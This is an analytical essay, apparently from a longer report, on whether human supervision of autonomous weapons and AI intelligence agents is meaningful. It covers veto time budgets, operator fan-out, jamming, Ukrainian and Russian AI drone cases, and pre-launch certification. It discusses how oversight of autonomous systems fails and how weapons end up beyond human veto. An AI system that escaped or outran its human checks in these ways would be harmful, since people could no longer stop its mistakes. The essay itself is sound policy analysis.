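The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. To explain the mistake, we would look at what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

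Davidovic thinks a ban on these uses would be unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human judgement as a central safeguard where it can't work, because doing so distracts from other measures. She also calls for new testing methods, including tests of people and agents together, and for safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. Where human judgement is still used, she would limit how far removed it can be from the outcome, with the limit depending on whether its purpose is safety, responsibility, dignity or institutional stability.

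She doesn't apply her conclusion to every weapon. She writes that human involvement can still reduce the safety risks of software that recognises objects for one-way attack drones. So a supervisor who can see what the drone sees could still help.

### Would a full record answer Davidovic?

The prosecutor in Davidovic's example fails because the video is missing from the file. Suppose ordinary software, not the language model, logged every picture the agent opened, every sensor it used and every source it could have used but didn't. The commander looking for the hostage could then open the three pictures and see that the blue is a tarpaulin. The log might also show that a fourth camera recorded the same blue on another truck. The log wouldn't show why the agent preferred the first three pictures, but the commander wouldn't need to know that to reject the answer.

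With a record like this, human judgement could meet Davidovic's own standard. It arguably did in the case of the Chinese ship. Officials traced a conclusion back to its source and found it false, so their judgement is a large part of the explanation for why the boarding didn't happen. The comparison is imperfect, since the analyst had apparently used a chatbot rather than an agent that directed its own search.

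The Minab and Belgrade cases raise a different difficulty for her argument. In both, the people who made the final decisions also relied on evidence that others, mostly humans, had selected. Replacing the people who select evidence with an agent changes who can answer for the selection, which matters for responsibility. But preventing wrongful attacks depends more on whether someone can recover what the selection left out.

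Davidovic's argument is stronger when the record is long. If an agent consulted 2,000 items, a person who spent ten seconds reading each one would need more than five and a half hours. They would need software to search the items, and if that software was another language model, her objection to AI monitoring AI would apply again.

Some of the most useful checks need no interpretation, though. A simple program can hold back any target whose use nobody has confirmed for five years, or any building with an unresolved note in another database. At Minab, the second rule could have brought up the analyst's 2019 note if someone had connected the two systems. Such rules fit Davidovic's call for safeguards that a language model doesn't interpret. They would not catch an agent that misread a recent, genuine report, such as one that took "small convoy" to mean soldiers when the patrol had seen families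 leaving a village. A person would have to read the patrol's own words before the attack to catch that mistake.

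## Is there time, attention and a working link to step in?

A supervisor with a clear picture and accurate intelligence can still fail to prevent a wrongful attack if the order to stop arrives too late or never reaches the weapon. The risk grows when one person supervises more weapons or when the enemy jams the radio links.

### The time budget

Five steps must happen between the first sign that an attack is wrong and the moment the weapon turns away. A veto works only if all five are finished before impact. If a drone's camera first shows a school bus pulling up beside the target 20 seconds before impact, the five steps together must take less than 20 seconds.

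| Step | Seconds taken | Seconds left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the supervisor's screen | 1 | 19 |
| The supervisor notices the bus | 4 | 15 |
| The supervisor judges whether to stop the attack | 8 | 7 |
| The stop order reaches the drone | 1 | 6 |
| The drone turns away (the abort margin) | 3 | 3 |

The supervisor succeeds with 3 seconds to spare. If a second drone begins a wrongful attack at the same moment, the supervisor is busy with the first, so the review of the second starts 12 seconds later. Stopping the second drone would then take 29 seconds, but it hits its target after 20. Even if the supervisor noticed both problems at once and only had to judge the second, the judgement would end one second after impact.

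A slow link can use up the 3 spare seconds. Small attack drones in Ukraine have signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officers. If a three-second delay affected both the incoming picture and the outgoing order, the sequence would take 21 seconds and fail. The picture would also be three seconds old, and a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in that time.

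Noticing is probably the least predictable step. The bored and tired operators discussed earlier might take 8 seconds to notice instead of 4, which would also make the veto a second too late. An average time is a poor basis for planning, because a supervisor who is fast enough on average may still be too slow in a large share of attacks.

Giving the supervisor more time before the strike helps much more than having them work faster. If the drones could circle for ten minutes before striking, the same person could in theory review 49 of them one after another, although nobody could keep that up for long.

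### How many weapons can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a formula called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before it can be left alone again. If a drone can search for 60 seconds by itself and then needs 12 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise an estimated six drones (60 ÷ 12 + 1). While the operator deals with one, the other five keep searching.

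The estimate of six drones assumes that they need attention one at a time. With six, the operator is busy every second, so if two need attention at once, one has to wait. Later versions of the formula add waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits 12 seconds on average, the estimate falls from 6 drones to 3.5.

A drone that attacks unless somebody stops it can't wait for the supervisor's attention the way a drone mapping a forest can. If all six drones in the earlier example begin attacks at once, the supervisor needs 77 seconds to stop them all but has only 20, so only the first veto arrives in time.

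Overlaps are common even when attacks start at random. Suppose a supervisor watches 12 drones, each of which starts an attack once every ten minutes on average. Reviewing every attack takes only 24% of the supervisor's time, and by the fan-out formula the supervisor could handle 51 drones. Yet about 15% of the attacks will start less than 9 seconds after another one, which is too soon for the supervisor to finish reviewing the first attack and still stop the second.

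Real attacks are likely to overlap more than this. Drones searching the same road will find the same convoy at the same time, and an enemy can send many targets at once to overload the supervisor. A supervisor's workload on a quiet day is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons that person can safely supervise.

Trials have shown that one person can direct many machines. In a 2021 exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload, which sometimes passed their threshold for overload, but usually only briefly. In an earlier simulation by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, operators could manage up to 12 highly automated Tomahawk missiles in flight, but did worse with 16.

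Neither trial measured how many wrongful attacks a supervisor could veto. The swarm commander mostly gave tasks to groups of robots, such as searching a building, which takes much less attention than judging each target. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reports that Pasika, a Ukrainian software program, lets one operator manage dozens of drones. An operator who can send that many drones to the right area may still be unable to check each one's target.

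In some swarms, the supervisor may not know which drone will strike next. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a Ukrainian system in which software calculates when each bomber should act, based on its distance to the target, remaining battery and munitions. The bombers keep attacking until they register the target as destroyed. If a supervisor called off only one bomber, another might carry out the same attack. The veto would have to apply to the target and reach every drone in the group.

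### Why jamming leads to more autonomy

Jamming means broadcasting radio noise strong enough to drown out the signals between a drone and its operator. CSIS describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukraine's own drones.

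Operators told CSIS that only about 10 to 15% of attacks by small, cheap drones succeed. CSIS puts success at around 70 to 80% when software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Some of the gain comes from making the drones easier to fly, but much of it comes from no longer needing a radio link near the target. An army that is short of soldiers and drones has an obvious reason to want this software.

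It also means that the supervisor tends to lose the veto where autonomy is most useful. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres a second and a jammer cuts its link 300 metres from the target. The stop order has to arrive at least 12 seconds before impact, although the drone needs only 3 seconds to turn away. With the times in the earlier example, the supervisor would have to start 26 seconds before impact, when the drone is still 650 metres from the target. If a bus arrives later than that, the supervisor can't stop the strike in time.

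Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy, by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag and limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs a pilot. But the popularity of these drones makes it hard to argue that jamming forces armies to give up the link between pilot and drone.

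### What Ukrainian pilots can do after lock-on

Most of the autonomy in Ukraine's small drones covers only the end of the flight, which engineers call terminal guidance. CSIS explains how it works on the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching live video. The screen also shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
2. If the signal gets too weak, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.
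3. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on.
4. The software steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

The VGI-9 isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person picks the target. It is closer to a fire-and-forget missile. But the pilot's decision can go out of date between lock-on and impact, and being able to nudge the drone towards a weak point doesn't mean being able to call off the attack.

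The length of that gap varies a lot. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the autonomous part of the flight at the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at 25 metres a second. The 17-second sequence in the first example would fit into the longest of these flights but not the shortest.

The software can also make a new mistake after the pilot has made the right choice. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. That error only made the drone miss its target, but the same swerve in a street could kill bystanders, and a pilot would have almost no time to respond.

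Terminal guidance is now in regular use in Ukraine, but pilots have mostly kept control until the final approach. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense. New York Times reporting reproduced in the AI Incident Database says that drones with autonomous features were in daily combat use by 2025, and describes one, a Bumblebee, that steered itself into a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that people still flew the drones by hand to the target area.

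Some manufacturers want to build drones that can find and attack targets by themselves. The maker of ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, which locks on from about a kilometre away, told CSIS that it was working towards such a drone. It said the kit could already carry out a preloaded mission to attack targets within a set zone without any communication. The software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, so someone has to decide before the flight which of these it may attack.

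### The reported test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, a report claimed that Ukraine had used drones to kill soldiers without any human choosing the targets, in a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Ten drones cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and struck, according to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died.

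The claim comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it, and officially Ukraine doesn't field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know, but he works in an industry that benefits from a reputation for advanced technology. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as established, whereas Small Wars Journal writes "if confirmed", which fits the public evidence better.

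If the account is accurate, the drones were off the loop by design, since they cut the link themselves. Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The only human judgement was therefore about the area. Nobody could have called off an attack on a surrendering soldier or a medic collecting the wounded.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

There is better evidence for an attack on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and, once close, choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided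 entirely by AI*). It hit a wall on the way and exploded.

Several findings suggest that nobody was controlling the drone:

- The drones that investigators examined carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation.
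- Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones, with stored pictures of the terrain for navigation.
- The computer's contents weren't encrypted, and officials said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

The missing antennas matter most for supervision, because without an antenna or a cable, an operator couldn't have seen the street or sent a stop order. An onboard computer shows only that a drone could process images, which a piloted drone with terminal guidance also does.

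Outsiders can't check all of this. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. But the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, as Meduza points out. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

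A supervisor might not have saved them. Local air defence officials said that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the operators intended to hit the petrol station, a supervisor who shared that intention would have let the attack go ahead. With a live picture, someone might still have turned the drone away when people ran into its path, or steered it clear of the wall. The case is strong evidence that armies are giving up the chance to intervene, but weaker evidence that intervention would have worked.

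Ukraine is testing such systems too. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that in Russian-occupied Crimea its forces had tried out drones that select their own targets. Meduza reported no known deaths from those tests.

Mistakes are also harder to learn from when a drone has no link. According to Small Wars Journal, such weapons may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators on the side under attack got their information because some drones failed to explode. The army that launched the drones may have learned less.

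### What should happen if the supervisor doesn't answer?

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a near-future Reaper drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle in a remote area. Its software predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and prompts the drone's operators to authorise a strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left. With one second left and no answer, the drone attacks and kills six noncombatants.

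The screen in this story displays a request for approval, but the weapon behaves as if it can proceed unless the operator vetoes it. An operator who thinks silence means "no" might reasonably keep deliberating. So the first requirement is that the display and the weapon follow the same rule, and that the operator knows that rule.

If the drone had needed approval to fire, the operator's hesitation would have saved the six people. The fighters would have reached the houses, and the army might have lost its chance to attack them or had to follow them until they left. That would have been a setback, but few commanders would call it worse than killing six noncombatants by mistake.

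When the drone was set to attack unless stopped, the operator had 14 seconds before it fired. Using the times from the first example, it takes exactly 14 seconds for the picture to arrive, for the operator to notice and judge it, and for the order to stop to reach the drone. The order would arrive just as the missile left, and a careful operator would almost always be too late.

Trabucco objects that requiring approval gives up the main advantage of autonomy, which is removing slower and fallible human thinking from the engagement. She also thinks the argument about the operator overlooks the planner who allowed strikes in remote areas. She is right that the planner's decision mattered. But the planner could have set the rule that the weapon does not attack without the operator's approval, which would have prevented the deaths in her example.

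The fifteen-second deadline is also questionable. It is the drone's own prediction of when the vehicle will reach the houses. Unless the software has already allowed for the missile's flight time, a missile fired from high altitude with one second left would probably land after that, so a countdown to launch can make a strike look safer than it is.

A third option, for weapons that can wait, is to give the supervisor a button that pauses an attack and let them judge afterwards whether to cancel it. In the first example, the supervisor would notice the problem, press the button and have the drone turning away within 9 seconds instead of 17. The supervisor could pause a second attack within 13 seconds and a third within 17, then study all three while the drones circled. In Trabucco's story, the pause would arrive after 6 seconds, well before the drone fired.

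Supervisors would probably pause attacks often, which would let some proper targets escape. Pausing also doesn't help when a ship's gun is defending against a missile, because the missile keeps approaching while the supervisor decides.

### What should happen if the link drops?

A weapon also needs a rule for when the supervisor can't answer because the link has failed. Designers have at least four choices.

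| When the link drops | What it achieves | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Break off | The weapon never attacks unsupervised | The enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and its explosive has to come down somewhere |
| Circle and wait | The supervisor may regain contact | The battery runs down, so the weapon needs a further rule for when it is nearly empty |
| Fly through, then ask again | The mission survives a narrow band of jamming | It fails if the target itself sits inside the jamming |
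| Continue the attack | Jamming doesn't protect the target | Nobody can stop a mistake |

A drone set to "continue" after losing contact may do one of two things. It may carry on towards a tank the pilot has already confirmed, in which case it is acting on a recent human choice, and the main danger is that something changes in the last few seconds. Or it may look for a target of its own, which makes it an off-the-loop weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 directive made a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. An army could allow the first behaviour in places where it would forbid the second.

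Every weapon has a point of no return, after which no order can prevent the harm. For a drone that flies at 25 metres a second and needs 3 seconds to turn away, that point is 75 metres from the target. If a jammer blocks the supervisor's orders over the last 300 metres, the supervisor has to act before the drone reaches the jamming. A countdown to impact would make supervisors think they have more time than they do. A more useful display would count down to the edge of the jamming or the last point where the drone can turn away, whichever comes first, though the crew often won't know exactly where the jamming starts.

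One safeguard is to make the drone check its link shortly before that point and turn away if nobody is on the other end. This protects people only if the supervisor is also watching, since a supervisor can be connected without being ready to use the veto.

The point of no return also limits what a rule can demand. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites a survey by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund of proposed standards for intervention, which range from "sufficient time for deliberation" to the ability to intervene "at any point in time". No gun could meet the second standard, because a supervisor can't stop a round after it is fired. The first is achievable, but it is too vague to apply until someone states how many seconds deliberation takes.

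### Why missile defence can manage with seconds

For decades, navies have accepted weapons that give a supervisor very little time to step in, and defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why other weapons should need more. A supervisor with five seconds can't study a target in detail. This may be acceptable on a warship at sea for reasons that have little to do with the supervisor's speed.

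Few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile, so the share of wrongful attacks should be low. There may be no civilians nearby, and wrongly vetoing an attack could sink the ship.

People have also done much of the thinking beforehand. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019), a board of officers and senior enlisted crew on American ships with the Aegis combat system reviews the coming mission before each deployment. The board prepares sets of automatic and semi-automatic behaviours, which the captain can then switch on. The supervisor only has to spot the rare case that the board didn't expect, rather than work out from scratch what a threat looks like.

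This applies reasonably well to land-based weapons that fire at incoming rockets over empty ground. It applies less well where friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky, as the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns showed. There, the supervisor has little time to step in, and an innocent aircraft can look like a threat for all of that time.

Guns that shoot down drones are a harder case. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which tracks drones and other aerial threats and automatically aims firearms at them. Like the missile in ship defence, a small drone carries no crew. But bullets that miss a drone over a town will land in the town. A supervisor with two seconds to decide would have to know both what the drone is and what lies behind it. Setting the gun, before it is switched on, so that it cannot fire in certain directions would protect people in the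 town better than a supervisor's veto.

The comparison mostly doesn't apply to drones that hunt vehicles or people. Short windows for stepping in are hardest to justify here, because the supervisor needs more time to judge and the army can more easily allow it.

Feldman and colleagues argue that if automated weapons work well, armed forces will gradually move people from making decisions to supervising, and then to the role of "killswitch operator", monitoring a weapon that is always on. A kill switch can still stop a weapon that keeps making mistakes, such as a gun that has begun firing at friendly aircraft. But someone who can only shut down the whole weapon may hesitate to do so over one doubtful target, especially if that would leave a ship undefended.

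## Can the human judgement be made before launch?

Even if nobody can judge an attack as it happens, people can still judge the weapon, the place and the mission beforehand. On Monday, a commander might authorise a drone to attack any rocket launcher it finds in a certain valley between 2 and 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Nobody would then have to examine each launcher at the time of the attack.

The main advantage of making the judgement before launch is time. The supervisor in the earlier time budget had 8 seconds to decide whether to stop a strike, while five planners have 40 working hours between them in a single day. They can read the test results, consult a lawyer and find out whether anyone lives in the valley. An engineer can warn them that the drone misreads vehicles in snow.

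People planning an attack on Monday can't know that a family's van will break down beside a launcher early the next morning. A supervisor with a live camera might see it. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a similar criticism of the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, in which humans exercise control when they plan an attack. They consider it largely unhelpful for targets that appear after the planning, and deeply problematic where there are civilians.

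### Certifying the target and the weapon

Mary Cummings, who also worked on the Tomahawk simulation described earlier, wrote the Technology and Society essay about people's errors under time pressure. She proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which would cover two things:

- The target. A senior decision-maker determines that it is legitimate, and under what conditions.
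- The weapon. Its makers and the armed force prove that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it responds better to unexpected events.

Cummings thinks a Tomahawk fired at a well-mapped building passes both tests, but that only a small percentage of targets are like that. Certifying the weapon wouldn't have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists, because the guided bomb hit the location the planners had chosen, about 500 yards from their intended target. Cummings accepts that people make such mistakes, but points out that it was at least clear who was accountable. That is a good answer about blame, but clear accountability wouldn't have prevented the deaths.

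She also wanted to end the protection from liability that US weapons manufacturers had for battlefield accidents, to give them more reason to test carefully. In 2019, she wrote that engineers didn't know how to test learned systems for possible errors. Nobody yet knew, therefore, how to meet her standard for most moving targets.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander use an "advance control directive" to set out what a weapon may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient records which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

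The commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down a fast simulated engagement to examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol to keep their attention from drifting. The document would cover the weapon's weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.

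Patients have used the medical version of these directives since the 1970s, and it has helped some people, including some with dementia. But Devitt reports extensive evidence that it fails to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and it is extremely hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth beforehand.

Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine won't change its mind about what it agreed to. This removes one cause of failure, but a battle can change at least as quickly as an illness. The weapon would also have to detect when events no longer matched the directive. Devitt gives the example of software that is 95% confident it has found an enemy truck when the enemy has only put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. She acknowledges that it can be very hard to know in advance when a system is untrustworthy.

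A directive would still be useful because other people could check it. A lawyer can question a written assumption before launch, and investigators can compare it with what happened. Devitt claims that if using an autonomous weapon is justified, there ought to be a directive that explains why. She doesn't claim that having a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable.

### Limits on target, area and duration

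Much of a directive would consist of limits. The weapon's hardware sets some of them. As Wood points out, a weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders can add limits on what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long.

**Target type.** Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Requiring all three sensors to agree wouldn't help much, because a bulldozer is also large, loud and heavy. The commander could add a camera, keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out, though someone would have to check that it isn't harvest time, when they may work through the night.

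**Area.** A drone that searches within one kilometre of a point covers about 3 square kilometres. If it searches within five kilometres, it covers about 79 square kilometres, and the planners have to know what is in that whole area.

The longer a weapon takes to strike after launch, the more likely a civilian is to arrive in the meantime. Suppose a civilian vehicle uses a track once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that one arrives during the 5 seconds between throwing a grenade and its explosion is about 1 in 7,000. The chance is about 10% during a one-hour drone flight and about 45% during a six-hour flight.

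Tight limits also let legitimate targets escape. A launcher that drives out of the permitted area is safe from the drone, and an enemy who works out where the boundary is can stay outside it.

### What can testing establish?

Suppose testers show a drone ordinary vehicles and count how often it would attack one. If it wrongly attacks a share r of them, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when r is more than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if there are no failures in n representative trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

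By this rule, 300 faultless trials show a failure rate below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The test is also hard to pass. A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

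A Tomahawk cost roughly $1 million when Cummings wrote, so firing 3,000 would have cost about $3 billion. It is much cheaper to mount a weapon's sensors and software on an ordinary aircraft and record what the weapon would have attacked. That tests whether the weapon recognises targets, but not whether it hits them.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough. The busy road in the earlier example had 50 launchers and 9,950 ordinary vehicles. A drone with that failure rate would attack about 10 ordinary vehicles along with the launchers, so one attack in six would be on the wrong target. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks would be on the wrong target, testers would need nearly 60,000 trials without a failure.

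The calculation assumes that the trials are like a random sample of the cases the weapon will meet. Suppose testers ran their 3,000 trials as follows, with no failures.

| Conditions | Trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry farmland by day | 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| Dry farmland at night | 500 | 1 in 167 |
| Snow | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| Town | 0 | None |

This table describes the weapon's operating envelope much better than the overall figure of 1 in 1,000. A commander who sends the drone into snow has only 100 trials to rely on, and one who sends it into a town has none. The number of trials can also mislead if the trials resemble each other, because we learn little about an eleventh lorry from a thousand pictures of the same ten.

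Random trials can't reliably predict how the software will perform against a deceptive enemy, because the difficult cases no longer appear at random. If one vehicle in 10,000 has markings that fool the software, 3,000 random trials have about a 74% chance of missing the problem. An enemy who discovers those markings can paint them on every decoy and park a decoy outside a clinic.

After a software update, the trial results can't be assumed to apply, because the trials tested a different program. Engineers can quickly run the recorded pictures through the new version, which would reveal many new faults. But if they also used those pictures to improve the software, a perfect score proves little about how it handles unfamiliar ones. They need new pictures for that, and 3,000 of them to establish the same bound from scratch. A weapon that keeps learning in the field has this problem continuously,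 which is one reason Wood excludes such weapons from his argument.

### Wood's argument for weapons that nobody can stop

Wood argues that judgement before launch can be enough even for an off-the-loop weapon. We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. A weapon doesn't decide anything. It carries out a process that people have designed and started.
2. People can control a process without controlling every outcome. A soldier doesn't lose control of a rifle because the wind might move the bullet.
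3. Commanders can narrow the range of things an autonomous weapon might do, by choosing its hardware, its target profile, and the place and time of its use.
4. Commanders who understand the weapon well enough to foresee that range, and set suitable limits, are using it to extend their own will.
5. This counts as meaningful human control and makes them responsible for the results.
6. Nobody has to watch the attack for any of this to be true. Armies already use anti-tank mines and long-range artillery, which nobody steers to the target.

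Wood concludes that an off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful human control, so the absence of a supervisor doesn't by itself make its use wrong. He doesn't present this as an argument for such weapons, and says that other ethical or legal principles may rule out particular weapons or uses. He also assumes that states act in good faith and that the people using the weapon are competent.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that these weapons can't respond to the moral reasons that matter. Wood replies with the example of an office thermostat that he can adjust only in the early morning. A colleague with a medical condition visits later, and the room is too cold for him. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but it is still under Wood's control, and the failure to plan for the visit is his. The example is persuasive about responsibility but much weaker about prevention,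 because the colleague may fall ill no matter who is responsible, and someone able to adjust the thermostat during the visit could have helped.

Others insist that people must control each individual attack. Wood answers that this would forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and that in law an "attack" can mean an operation larger than a single strike. He is right that the demand is too broad to apply to every weapon, but accepting a ship's automatic gun doesn't require accepting a drone that searches a town for vehicles to attack.

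The objection that commanders can't predict what the weapon will meet is harder to answer. Wood compares them to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing civilians may be inside. The soldier takes a risk but still controls the grenade. But that risk lasts only seconds. On the track described earlier, a civilian vehicle is nearly 700 times as likely to arrive during an hour's flight as during those few seconds. Wood accepts that longer distances and times will probably call for more extensive precautions, and for some missions no precaution short of a live check may be enough.

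Critics might also doubt that states will act in good faith. Wood responds that if they don't, no rule will matter. But states can also make honest mistakes. In 2003 the Army seems to have sincerely trusted the Patriot's automatic mode. Requiring competence excludes such cases in principle. From Wood's argument we can therefore learn when using an off-the-loop weapon could be permissible, but not how often real armies would meet the conditions.

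Wood makes a good case that having a person at the final step doesn't always make an attack more human. People who defer to a decision-support system may hand over their judgement to it, even though they make the final choice. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have exercised less judgement than a commander who spends a day deciding where a drone may fly.

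### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and make the two strictest the default. They reject both a single rule for all weapons and reliance on planning alone.

| Level | Division of work | Where they might allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere (default) |
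| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere (default) |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Targets that planners have already identified and mapped, or structured settings where a person confirms there are no civilians |
| 4 | The weapon selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

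Any exception to the default would be an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe the weapon's task, where it would be used and how it works, and the "then" part would state the level of control. Swarming, learned decision-making and circling in search of targets would each be a reason for stricter control.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human involvement, which makes sense when testing has so many gaps. But the exception for defensive weapons, as stated, depends on the task and not on the surroundings. In the 2003 war, the Patriot batteries defending occupied sites shot down friendly aircraft. A rule that also required airspace with no friendly or civilian aircraft would fit the evidence better.

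The exceptions would also need international agreement, which looks distant. UN talks in November 2026 ended without a firm commitment to regulate these weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. An armed force could still adopt graded control as its own policy.

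### Sharing the responsibility

The philosopher Miller (2025) also wants to prohibit off-the-loop weapons. He finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon that nobody can override, rather than one that somebody can. Jamming is one reason, as the drones in Ukraine show. But he prefers in-the-loop weapons wherever they can do the job, and accepts on-the-loop weapons only under restrictive conditions. He describes three situations:

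- There is time to judge each target. The weapon waits before firing, and people have enough information to decide whether to override it.
- A large number of enemy aircraft attack at once, where there are no civilians. Nobody could judge each aircraft, but a person can stop the weapon from starting, or halt it at any point.
- A single attacker is close to civilians and could cause massive loss of life. Somebody could physically override the weapon, but has no time for an informed judgement.

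Miller treats the mass attack and the single attacker as moral dilemmas where using the weapon could be justified, depending on the stakes. In the mass attack, the supervisor's main job is to judge whether the whole group is hostile, since the weapon could mistake allied aircraft for enemy ones. With the single attacker, the veto adds almost nothing, and nearly all the human judgement has to be made earlier, in the decision to deploy the weapon.

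Miller would hold the people involved jointly responsible. In his example, a soldier reports a man burying a roadside bomb, analysts confirm the report from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, together with the others, for the killing. Armed forces can assign such duties in advance, and Miller thinks there may be grounds for holding a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome. With an on-the-loop weapon, the commanders who decide together to deploy it share responsibility for what it does.

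This makes it harder for anyone to blame the machine. It prevents wrongful attacks only if the people involved check different things. Miller wants analysts to reach objective, independent conclusions, even though commanders decide whether to act on them.

### A ship at sea

Suppose a warship is about to cross open sea where it may come under missile attack. Beforehand, its officers limit automatic fire to objects flying towards the ship below 100 metres at more than 200 metres a second. Helicopters are too slow to match this profile, and airliners cruise far too high. The officers also block fire towards friendly ships.

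The supervisor now has much less to judge. The main remaining danger is a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship, so the supervisor mostly needs to know whether one is in the area. If the nearest friendly aircraft is hundreds of kilometres away, almost all the judgement has been made beforehand, and the supervisor only needs to watch for a malfunction.

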